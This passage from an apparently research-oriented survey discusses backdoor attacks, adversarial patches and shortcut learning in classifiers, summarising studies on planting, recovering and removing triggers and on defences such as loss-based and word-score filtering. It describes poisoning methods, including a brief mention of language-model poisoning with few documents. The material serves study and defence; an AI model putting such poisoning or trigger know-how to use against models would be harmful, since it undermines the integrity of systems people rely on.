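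They also inserted patches digitally at random positions, testing each size on 400 images. In some tests they optimised the patch on four networks and attacked a fifth. The patches were far more effective than an ordinary picture of a toaster, but reliably fooling an unfamiliar network took a much larger change than an attack made for one image requires. Other researchers had fooled classifiers on most CIFAR-10 images by changing a single pixel, but they chose that pixel separately for each image and did not aim for a particular wrong class. The printed patch had some effect on a commercial image-recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

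Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch exploits the way people label photographs. A picture may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which object is the most salient. The patch would then work by being more salient than any real object. The poor results with the toaster picture fit this account, since that picture also showed the target class but lacked the optimised pattern. Whatever the exact reason, the network acquired this sensitivity through ordinary training, without anyone planting it. Different networks share some of these sensitivities, so researchers can reuse the patches as a test. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) is a benchmark dataset of patches optimised on several models together, for measuring how well other models withstand them.

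| Route | What the attacker must control | When the cue enters | Does it affect a clean model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Some of the training images or labels | During training | Hardly |
| Altered weights | The model file, or the memory of the computer running it | After training, before or during use | Hardly |
| Adversarial patch | Part of the scene or image, and usually a similar model for the optimisation | At test time | Yes |

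The trigger of Liu and colleagues shows why the table entry for altered weights is "hardly". It excites a unit in the original network, but has little effect on the output until the attacker changes the weights. Liu and colleagues retrained the last layers of an age-recognition network to recognise gender, starting once from the original network and once from the version with the backdoor. The trigger lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.8% in the first retrained network, and from 76.2% to 56.0% in the second.

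### Triggers the attacker never used

A backdoored model may also respond to patterns that its attacker never chose. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tested whether someone could control such a model without knowing the trigger or having training data. They observed that an image with the trigger is itself an adversarial example for the poisoned classifier, although the change to the image may be large. A search for adversarial examples might therefore lead back to something like the trigger.

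An ordinary search mostly produces what looks like noise, because a standard network reacts to many tiny changes that mean nothing to a person. Sun and colleagues therefore ran the search on a smoothed version of the classifier:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P[f(D(x + δ)) = c]

Here f is the poisoned classifier, δ is random noise and D is a separate network that removes noise from images. The smoothed classifier takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, which makes it harder to fool with a tiny change. When the researchers allowed large changes, dense patches of colour appeared in the adversarial images, often in colours from the hidden trigger. A person then picked out a suspicious region and either cropped it or made a plain square in one of its colours. The researchers added this crop or square to other images as a new trigger.

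They tried this on classifiers with two or five ImageNet classes, poisoned in three ways. In a five-class classifier with a BadNets backdoor, the original trigger succeeded 72.6% of the time, while two of the new ones reached 89.2% and 85.8%. The new triggers did better than the original for all six classifiers in the comparison. Random crops from the same adversarial images succeeded at most 20.4% of the time, so the person's choice of region mattered.

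The comparison with the original trigger is less striking than it sounds, partly because some of the original triggers were fairly weak. Also, for two of the three poisoning methods, Sun and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on other data. Such a backdoor has to rely on features that the network already computes, which may make substitute triggers easier to find.

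The method also worked on models that other people had poisoned. Sun and colleagues tested it without the exact triggers on TrojAI, a benchmark of clean and backdoored classifiers in rounds of increasing difficulty. Across 20 poisoned classifiers per round, the average success rate was 98.8% in the easiest round and 82.2% in the hardest, excluding backdoors that used a filter over the whole image.

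The new triggers could have been adversarial patches that would fool any network, so the researchers applied the same procedure to clean classifiers. In a small user study, five people with basic knowledge of machine learning used the method to build triggers for models from the easiest round. Their triggers succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. The participants also used these triggers to judge which models were poisoned, and were right in 89% of cases. A second group, which worked from adversarial examples of the unsmoothed classifier, was right in 68%. Some clean models made more mistakes with the patches on, but in the TrojAI examples they still classified more than half of the images correctly.

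Sun and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to a poisoned classifier can control it. That person would need the weights, because the search uses them to calculate how the output changes with each pixel. Someone who can only upload pictures to a website could not run the method as described. The method also covers only patch triggers, not backdoors triggered by warping the image.

Later work used the difference between poisoned and clean models to find the target class. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, start from one clean image and search for a change that moves it into a given class. The same change also works on other images if that class is the attacker's target, but barely does for normal classes. For backdoored ImageNet classifiers, the recovered patterns had success rates close to 100% and closely resembled the original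 triggers. Recovering a trigger is much like searching for the smallest adversarial patch that works on every image, and a backdoor makes such a patch unusually easy to find. Sun and Kolter take the comparison to adversarial patches from earlier research.

### Removing the trigger without removing the backdoor

If many patterns can activate a backdoor, a repair that deals with only one of them may be incomplete. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* in terms of the network's internal features. In their experiments, these are the 512 numbers φ(x) that the network computes for an image just before its final layer. To get a backdoor direction, d, they subtract the average features of clean images from the average features of the same images with the trigger, then scale the result to length one.

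To check that d reflects the effect of the trigger, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% after 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. They argue that many different changes to an image can produce this same shift, because the network compresses many pixel values into far fewer features. The argument relies on assumptions about how the features are arranged, so it is closer to an explanation than to a theoretical proof, which is what their abstract calls it.

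Their attack looks for such a change in each image separately. It maximises

log P(t | x) + β (φ(x) · d)

while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The first term raises the probability of the target class t. The second rewards features that point in the backdoor direction, and β sets how much this counts.

Abad and colleagues applied published repair methods to CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of backdoor, then ran the attack. BAN, which retrains the network while disturbing its units, reduced the original triggers' success rates to between 8.6% and 21.1%, but the new perturbations succeeded on 74.2% to 87.5% of images. After NAD, which trains the network to imitate the inner layers of a clean one, the original triggers succeeded 7.9% to 10.4% of the time and the new perturbations 63.4% to 85.0%. The new perturbations' success rates are high, but lower than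 the "more than 90%" that they claim in the paper's introduction for alternative triggers after defences.

The researchers also tried to repair the network by retraining it on images with the new perturbations and the correct labels. When they repeated the attack on the BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, freshly made perturbations still succeeded 97.2% of the time, even with changes of at most 8 out of 255 per pixel.

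The results support testing a repaired model with other patterns, because a low success rate for the known trigger does not show that the model is safe. The results are weaker evidence that the original backdoor is still there. Clean networks are also vulnerable to perturbations made for one image and one target class, and Abad and colleagues report no test of their attack on a clean network, so we can't tell how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the backdoor rather than from weaknesses that any such network would have.

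The second term of the formula is meant to separate the two, but may not do so fully. Moving the features along d raises the target class's score, so any successful attack on that class may end up partly aligned with d. In line with this, a standard attack using only the first term succeeded on 98.2% of images for the unrepaired BadNets network on CIFAR-10, and its perturbations could end up in the same region of feature space.

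Calculating d also requires the original trigger, so someone without it could not run the attack as tested, though they could use Sun and colleagues' method. A single pattern that worked across many images on a repaired network, but failed on a clean one, would be much better evidence that the backdoor had survived. Abad and colleagues leave searching for such universal triggers to future work.

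## Why a network learns the trigger so readily

A model with only two inputs is enough to show how training plants a backdoor without affecting clean inputs. The first input, s, is the task evidence: +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The second, t, is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. A logistic model combines them into a score and turns the score into p, the probability of the positive label:

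score = 4s + wt

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The weight of 4 means that the model already knows its task. The weight on the trigger, w, starts at 0. The attacker adds examples that have s = −1 and t = 1 but carry a false positive label. In each training step, an example changes w in proportion to

(y − p) t

where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. Clean examples have t = 0, so they leave w alone. A poisoned example contributes 1 − p, which is always above zero, so every poisoned example pushes w upward. The push is 0.98 at w = 0, 0.50 at w = 4 and 0.02 at w = 8, by which point the model has nearly stopped changing.

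| Example | Label in training | Score | p at w = 0 | p at w = 4 | p at w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, s = +1, t = 0 | positive | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Clean, s = −1, t = 0 | negative | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Poisoned, s = −1, t = 1 | positive (false) | w − 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

At w = 8 the trigger outweighs the task evidence, and the model gives a triggered negative example a 0.98 probability of being positive. The two clean rows do not change with w, so clean accuracy cannot be used to detect the trigger. In a real network, clean and triggered images share most of the weights, so clean accuracy sometimes drops slightly.

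The model also explains Turner and colleagues' results with correctly labelled poisoned examples. Stamping the trigger on a positive example gives s = +1 and t = 1. The model already classifies this example correctly, so at w = 0 the example pushes w up by only 0.02, about 1/55 as much as a mislabelled one. Weakening the task evidence to s = 0 raises the push to 0.5. But then w = 4 is enough to fit the poisoned examples, and at test time a triggered negative example scores −4 + 4 = 0, which makes both classes equally likely. To get w up to 8, the attacker needs poisoned examples whose task evidence points to the wrong class, and the adversarial perturbations produced such examples.

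### Room for an extra rule

The trigger was easy to add because no clean example used the second input. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, generalize this observation in a theorem for problems with two classes. They define the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still agreeing with the true rule on ordinary inputs. A backdoor that meets their definition of success is possible if this capacity is at least one for the triggers the attacker may use, and impossible if it is zero. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k different triggers at once.

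For a linear classifier, the capacity is at least the number of dimensions that the clean data leave unused. The two-input model has one such dimension. Handwritten digits have many because the corner pixels are nearly always dark, which helps explain why a white square in the corner worked so well on Khan and Abusager's logistic regression. With enough unused dimensions, even a trigger in a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the clean data lie.

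A classifier can also have no spare capacity for learning a trigger. Suppose the clean data fill a whole convex region, and the classifier divides it with a straight boundary through the origin. Any tilt of the boundary to fit a trigger would misclassify some clean inputs. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when the clean data fill the space. For example, if a classifier on a line can switch between its two labels more often than the true rule requires, it can use two extra switches to make an exception too small to affect its accuracy.

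In the theorem, the number of poisoned examples sufficient to plant a backdoor does not depend on the number of clean ones. This agrees with the language-model experiment in which about 250 documents worked at every size. However, the sufficient number grows with the complexity of the classifier, and for a network with millions of weights it would be far larger than the few dozen pictures that worked in practice. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why a backdoor is possible than for predicting how many poisoned examples it takes.

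It also assumes that the learner accepts any classifier that fits the training data. Manoj and Blum show that a learner who limits the size of the weights and requires every example to lie a certain distance from the boundary cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned dataset if the trigger is small. Similarly, if the designer capped w at 4 in the two-input model, the poisoned examples would stay at a probability of 0.50, and their high loss would make them detectable.

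### Fast learning from few examples

Real networks learn the trigger early. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the data). For six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on the poisoned images also fell faster when the attack was stronger or the poisoning rate higher.

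The two-input model does not predict this order. If both weights started at zero and 10% of the examples were poisoned, the weight on the task evidence would at first rise eight times as fast as w, because far more examples increase it. But the model reduces the task evidence to a single number, whereas birds in photographs vary in shape, colour and pose, so a network needs many features to recognise them all. The trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, so one simple rule lowers the loss on all of them at once. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, and argue that an attacker can't easily avoid the problem because a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned examples.

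Turner and colleagues found mislabelled poisoned images among those with the highest loss, but they computed the loss with a classifier that had never learned the trigger. When a network trains on the poisoned set, the same images are soon among those with the lowest loss.

Deleting the images with the lowest loss works poorly as a defense. Some poisoned images have a high loss even though the average is low, and two of the attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images, so missing a few can be enough for an attack to work. By about the twentieth epoch, many clean images have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore separate the two groups with a training procedure that pushes an image's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5. The loss of clean images stays near that value, while the loss of many poisoned images still falls well below it. After 20 epochs, the procedure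 sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, then trains the network to do badly on those and well on the rest.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this defence lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, with clean accuracy at 84.8% compared with 83.6% for the undefended networks. It was less effective against a pattern blended over the whole image, which still succeeded 16.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24.6% on a set of German road signs. The researchers suspect that such patterns resemble variation found in clean photographs. How quickly the network learned an attack does not fully explain how well the defence worked, because the defence almost eliminated two of the attacks that the network had learned more slowly.

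In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested how few examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation. They added a pattern to between one and a few thousand images of one class, left the labels correct, and trained networks on three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then counted the test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With a pattern of strong random noise, three altered images were enough to increase this count significantly in all six combinations of dataset and class, and in some cases one was enough.

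The effect measured here is weaker than the one an attack success rate measures, since a rise in probability from 0.05 to 0.16 counts even if the predicted class stays the same. That is one reason why three correctly labelled images could have an effect here when hundreds of stamped images had none in Turner and colleagues' experiments. Noise spread over the whole image generally had more effect than a small mark. Clean accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on test images with the pattern fell considerably.

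Rare correlations can also leak private information. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier whose training set contained a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier became more likely to label anyone in front of pink as Blair, so an outsider could infer that the picture had been in the training set. Adding random noise to the inputs and penalising large weights both weakened such correlations. In the two-input model, a penalty on w would have much the same effect, because a handful of poisoned examples could not outweigh it.

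### Where in the network the backdoor sits

Some researchers have looked for an explanation in the network's design. Many image networks, including the ResNet family, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output:

output = f(z) + γz

z is the input, f is the layer's own calculation and γ is normally 1. Engineers sometimes call these connections shortcuts, but the word here refers to a path through the network and has nothing to do with misleading cues. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, suspected that the two might still be related, because information about a simple trigger could travel easily along such a path.

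Gradually lowering γ in one layer at a time of backdoored ResNet-18 networks reduced the attack success rate faster than clean accuracy in certain layers. These layers were similar for the two attacks examined, a visible patch and a warp. Removing the connection entirely usually did too much damage. In a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets trigger, it cut the success rate from 97.0% to 0%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 14.3%. The success rate may have reached zero simply because the damaged network had stopped predicting the target class.

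Retraining the affected layer on clean images restored clean accuracy to 89.1%, and the success rate stayed at 0.3%. When the researchers retrained the same layer with its skip connection in place, the success rate was still 96.7%. Weakening the connection therefore helped remove this backdoor, but it did little to prevent one. When they used a small γ throughout training, the attacks worked almost as well as before. The backdoor may pass through skip connections where they exist, but networks without them, such as VGG, are also vulnerable.

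More recent work on naturally occurring shortcuts also suggests that a shortcut's location in a network depends on the network's design. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scores individual units by how much they depend on a spurious feature, in convolutional networks and in vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and compare them). The units only partly separated spurious features from other features, and the degree of separation varied between designs. Switching off a few suspicious units is therefore unlikely to remove a shortcut cleanly from every network.

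### Which cue a network uses

In a poisoned dataset the trigger has an advantage, because it is the only cue that gives the required answer on mislabelled images. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when several cues instead predict the label equally well. They adapted a psychological test in which people work out a rule for sorting cards. They trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation were each enough to identify the class with perfect accuracy. For instance, every object in one class might be small, square and red.

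The researchers then tested the networks on mixed combinations. If a network gives a small blue triangle the label that went with blue in training, it has used colour. With three classes, a network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% when the correct answer follows colour and 33.3% when it follows any other property. Three quite different designs scored close to 100% for colour, and the result was stable over ten random starting points. One of them, ResNet20, also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers excluded colour, size became the main cue. On photographs of faces, the networks made most use of ethnicity, followed by gender and then age, so a bias attribute can be the easier cue.

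Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. They estimated the complexity of a cue from the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn its labels with a training error below 1%. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. This is the order in which ResNet20 used the cues. The theoretical argument is that if someone picked a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function f would have an upper limit of roughly

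2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Simple functions can therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to end at one of them. A plain square in a fixed corner is presumably a very simple cue, although the researchers did not measure the complexity of backdoor triggers.

The result calls for caution because the comparison covers only four cues, and the estimate of complexity comes from the same kind of network whose behaviour it is meant to explain. A second test also gave a slightly different order. The researchers took a network that relied on one cue, disturbed its weights and retrained it on the ambiguous pictures to measure how large a disturbance was needed to make it switch cues. Colour was again the most stable cue and orientation the least, but this time shape was more stable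 than size.

#### Predictive cues and available cues

Simplicity also doesn't predict which cue a network will rely on when one cue is larger or stronger than another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input, for instance because it covers many pixels. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of either helped to predict the class. The two cues were about equally simple, since each was the colour of one object. Yet when the circle was larger, ResNet-18 relied on its colour more than a statistically optimal classifier would. When the circle was four times the square's size, this happened even if the circle's colour predicted the class less reliably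 than the square's.

To study the effect more precisely, researchers generated data from two hidden features, multiplying each by an adjustable factor, called the amplification, and adding the results. Linear models relied on the features in nearly the optimal proportion. A single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to bias the network towards the amplified feature, and adding more layers increased the bias.

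Their theory gives a simple rule for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. In an approximation, such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

a × μ

where a is the amplification and μ measures how far apart the two classes are on that feature. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The less reliable feature would therefore win once its amplification exceeded the other's by about 24%. This is a guide to the direction of the effect and not a usable threshold. The derivation rests on several simplifications, and the difference first shows up in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity.

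Networks show the same tendency with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to classify birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. As the background became a better predictor in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background's share of the picture or removing its colour helped the network recognise the bird.

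Availability would help explain why larger squares and sunglasses made better triggers than small squares and reading glasses, and why noise spread over a whole image had more effect than a small mark. A network can also fail to use a perfectly predictive cue that is hard to extract, and designers have planted cues that their models ignored. But a model can learn a backdoor without a bias toward easily extracted cues. The logistic model at the start is linear and still learns the trigger, because the trigger always predicts the label correctly in the poisoned data and even an optimal classifier would use it.

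Changes to the training procedure can make a cue less available. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) randomly shifted a spurious mark by up to two pixels in each epoch and left the rest of the picture unchanged. Accuracy on test images improved significantly. They argue that the shifting made the mark harder to learn, so the task features influenced the weights more. This fits the earlier finding that augmentation weakened a trigger in one corner but not one repeated in all four.

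The theory is still developing. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks learn, which also underlies the rule for ReLU networks above. The paper identifies shortcuts with the kernel's leading eigenfunctions, roughly the patterns such a network fits first. It also reports that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the two properties are harder to separate in practice than in Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data.

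It also reports that, on the bird photographs, its measure detected a shortcut that took effect before the network had learned the true label but missed one that took effect later. Any defence that looks for cues only in the first few epochs may also miss late shortcuts.

### When every training image carries a cue

When every training image of a class carried the trigger, Turner and colleagues' network failed on clean images of that class. Some researchers cause this failure deliberately in all classes at once, so that nobody can train a useful classifier on pictures published without permission for that use. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, added one of three cues to each image and left the labels correct:

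- a scattering of pixels at full brightness, in a fixed arrangement for each class
- a half-transparent watermark showing the number of the class in handwritten digits
- a faint checkerboard of lighter and darker squares, again fixed for each class

The pixel cue uses the patch formula with a different mask for each class. On CIFAR-10 it changed an average of only 22 of the 3,072 values in an image. A ResNet-18 trained on the original images reached an accuracy above 70% on clean test images, but one trained with any of the three cues reached at most about 40%. On ImageNet, accuracy stayed below 30% with the pixel or watermark cue, compared with more than 50% for unaltered images. The network reached 90% accuracy on its own altered training images, so what it had learned was of little use without the cue.

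In the two-input model, suppose t is +1 or −1 and always agrees with s, and both weights start at zero. Every example then pushes both weights up equally, so the task evidence would still give the right answer without the trigger at test time. Training fails only if the network learns the cue sooner than the task features. Once the cue has brought the loss close to zero, 1 − p is close to zero for every example, so the other weights get little further push.

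Even then, the network learns a fair amount about the objects as well as the cue. Its accuracy is near 40%, whereas guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 gives 10%. The baseline of 70% is also low for this dataset, since networks in other experiments exceeded 90%. The researchers used the same training procedure for all versions, which makes the comparison fair, but someone who tried harder to learn from the data might reach a higher accuracy.

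*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) replaces the handmade cues with noise that people can't see. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this noise lowers the loss. With δ_i for the noise on image i, limited in size, the procedure looks for the noise and the weights that together minimise

L(F_θ(x₁ + δ₁), y₁) + … + L(F_θ(x_N + δ_N), y_N)

The noise already makes the loss easy to reduce, so a network trained on these images learns little that transfers to clean ones. The noise can be the same for a whole class or different for each image, and it can cover the whole image or only a small patch. *Unlearnable Examples* also tests the noise on face recognition and presents it as protection for personal photographs, though its conclusion acknowledges many practical obstacles to large-scale use. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a common interpretation, that such noise supplies textures that are easier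 to learn than the object.

The name "unlearnable" overstates the effect. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) cite earlier evidence that networks trained on unlearnable data still contain useful features. Such a network can classify better after someone freezes its inner layers and trains a new final layer on a small set of clean images. They also trained 70 networks on each of six kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10 data and 70 on clean data, then compared which units tended to activate together. Each unlearnable group differed clearly from the clean one, and the networks that differed most tended to gain least from retraining the final layer.

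#### Undoing the cue

Someone training on the protected images can try to make the cue unreliable. Strong augmentation stopped the fainter version of the brightness cue from working, and Evtimov and colleagues recommend a stronger, more visible one. The scattered pixels still worked under both augmentation and random noise.

Adversarial training is more effective against the invisible noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that it lets a network learn from the protected images. The noise makes the ordinary training loss small, but adversarial perturbations of the images can still raise it a great deal. The paper suggests that the protection fails because these perturbations keep the loss high during adversarial training, which still pushes the network to use other features. It proposes noise that keeps the loss low even under the worst permitted perturbation.

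The result depends on how large the cue is compared with the changes the adversary may make. Invisible noise is about as small as those changes, so the adversary can largely cancel it. A bright white square would survive them, so adversarial training would not penalize the network for using it.

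## How far a backdoor and an ordinary shortcut are the same thing

A classifier that recognises pneumonia by a hospital's metal token has learned the same kind of rule as one that predicts a label from a white square. In both cases, a feature unrelated to the task predicts the label in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally describes an attacker who stamps squares on images as adding an input feature that is spuriously correlated with the label. Its definition does not depend on intent, and the survey groups the attack with the photographer's signature on the waterbird pictures because both correlations come from how someone put the dataset together.

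### Why a trigger can pass for a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use this to question the many defences that treat poisoned images as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. In that field, most of the data come from a distribution with a known structure, such as a bell curve, so a method can look for points that don't fit. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so it is unclear what would make a poisoned photograph an outlier.

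The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture from another class. A cat in a hat is a fairly plausible picture, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it. An attacker may not even need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and earlier research found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

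The hats are the stronger example. A tennis ball is a task feature of its own class, and a picture with a ball in it does show one, so that error partly reflects the rule that each picture has a single label. The examples also don't prove that detection fails in practice. They support a narrower claim, that any defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four such assumptions in earlier defences, each of which can fail:

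| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images form separate groups in the network's internal features | An attacker who knows the defence designs the attack to keep them mixed |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned images do not improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker keeps the labels correct, so the images may still teach the task |
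| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few images |

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the success of the attack. They treat a feature as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a red square. For each feature, g(k) is the average output of trained models on images with that feature when exactly k of their training images had it too. The output here is the margin by which a model favours the label given in the dataset. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

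s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is stronger the more a model changes when one more image containing it is added to the training set. One more photograph of a rare dog breed, for example, helps a model recognise that breed a good deal, while one more photograph with grass in it changes little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training images. Strengths are compared at a fixed point, which in most of the experiments is when half of the poisoned images are in the training set.

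A successful trigger has almost no effect on a model trained without poisoned images and a large effect on one trained with them, so g must rise steeply somewhere. If another feature rose more steeply, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's trigger first. The method therefore doesn't try to distinguish planted features from accidental ones, and it would also flag a strong natural feature, even one needed for the task.

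The search does not require knowing what the trigger looks like. For each attack, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a simple formula for each image z:

output on z ≈ the sum of w(z, i) over all training images i that the network saw

where w(z, i) estimates how much training image i raises the output on z. Poisoned images raise the output on one another, so the researchers looked for the group of images with the largest total mutual effect, after a correction for images that affect everything. Checking every group would take far too long. They started from random groups instead and swapped images in and out as long as the total improved, 1,000 times for each group size they tried. Finally, they removed the images that appeared most often in the resulting groups, usually 10% of the training set, and trained a new network on the rest.

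In eight attacks, the undefended networks classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered images correctly. With the defence, they classified 83.1% to 85.1% correctly, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better against six of the attacks and needed far less computation than training 100,000 networks. It relies on the assumption that training on poisoned images doesn't help a network classify clean ones. In the other two attacks, the poisoned images had correct labels and no adversarial perturbation, and the earlier method reached 82.3% and 71.3%, while the new one reached 84.0% and 84.7%.

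The strongest-feature assumption failed in one attack with 5% of the images poisoned. Each random half of the training data contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. But the researchers found the failure by checking their estimates against a list of the poisoned images, which a defender would not have.

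### Where the two differ in practice

An attacker chooses the cue for a backdoor, whereas a natural shortcut relies on whatever cue the data happen to contain. The attacker can make a trigger reliable or disguise it, but it may be hard to do both. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme behind the TrojAI benchmark, describe an ImageNet network in which the organisers of a 2024 competition planted 16 backdoors. The four patch triggers worked 92.0% to 98.0% of the time. Eight others used everyday objects, such as a fork or a carrot, and worked 17.6% to 42.8% of the time. This is a single network, but it suggests that a trigger disguised as a natural feature may be about as unreliable as a natural feature.

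Defenders can use this difference in strength. Reese and colleagues optimised patches against clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers to see whether the clean ones had equally serious weaknesses. Large patches worked on both. When the patches were on the sign and as small as the planted triggers, some reached very high success rates, but only on poisoned classifiers. Many of these patches were copies of the attacker's trigger. Among patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% made the classifier assign the signs to the same wrong class as that trigger did.

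An attacker can narrow the gap by accepting a weaker trigger. The programme tested its detectors on language models whose backdoors were too unreliable for the official rounds. For question answering, the detectors did only slightly worse than on reliable backdoors. In a later round, four detectors separated clean and poisoned models perfectly, but their performance varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

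A planted trigger is usually rare, while a natural shortcut, such as the water behind waterbirds, may appear in most images of a class. One defence that relies on rarity divides the training data into many parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. A few poisoned images can corrupt only a few of these models, but a common shortcut would presumably affect them all. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that the defence's guarantees cover only a small number of poisoned images if accuracy is to stay competitive. Rarity also helps to distinguish a trigger from a common shortcut, but not from a rare feature that the task needs.

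The trigger's absence from ordinary test sets mainly helps the attacker. Datasets with a natural shortcut often include exceptions, such as landbirds photographed over water, and several methods for detecting shortcuts depend on these exceptions. The owner of a backdoored model usually has no triggered images with their true labels, and so has no such group to test.

An attacker can also add the trigger to almost any image, and some natural shortcuts allow this too. Reese and colleagues imagine a military base that builds a football pitch because a satellite-image classifier associates pitches with schools. Other natural cues can't be added to an image. In a real satellite-image classifier, the error rate for military facilities was significantly different in pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. An adversary could exploit that only by choosing when to be photographed. The analysts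 chose that hour because it showed the largest effect of the many time windows they tried, so the effect is probably exaggerated.

Because a trigger works on many images, a defender can search for it without having seen it, as Sun and Kolter did. This method, called trigger inversion, uses the differences between backdoors and shortcuts most directly, but it can also find natural features that have the same effect as a trigger.

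### Filtering text by its suspicious words

The parallel has also given defenders methods from research on ordinary dataset flaws. In collections for testing whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "nobody" and "never" go with the answer "contradiction" so often that models learn to rely on them. Researchers had already used a statistical score to find such words. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used it to find triggers:

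z = (q − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

- p is the label's share of all training texts.
- q is its share among texts that contain the word.
- n is the number of texts that contain the word.

Suppose half of all film reviews are negative. A word that appears in 100 reviews, 60 of them negative, scores (0.6 − 0.5)/0.05 = 2. If all 100 are negative, the score is 10. A word that appears in only four reviews, all negative, also scores 2, so even a perfect correlation does not give a high score if the word is very rare.

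The filter removes every text containing a word whose score is roughly 18 or more standard deviations from the average. A variant scores grammatical structures the same way. Neither requires a trained model or a clean dataset.

He and colleagues tested the filters on four text collections with 20% of the training examples poisoned. For film reviews with rare trigger words, the two filters together lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 9.0%. A model trained on unpoisoned data also gave the target label to 9.0% of triggered reviews, so the backdoor no longer had a measurable effect. The word filter alone caught all the poisoned reviews in this test and removed almost no clean ones, while the combined filters removed 16.7% of the clean reviews. Even so, average clean accuracy changed by at most about 0.3 points on each collection.

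An attack that rephrased sentences to fit a fixed grammatical pattern was harder to stop. On news articles, the filters removed about 93% of the poisoned examples, but the rest were enough to plant the backdoor, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

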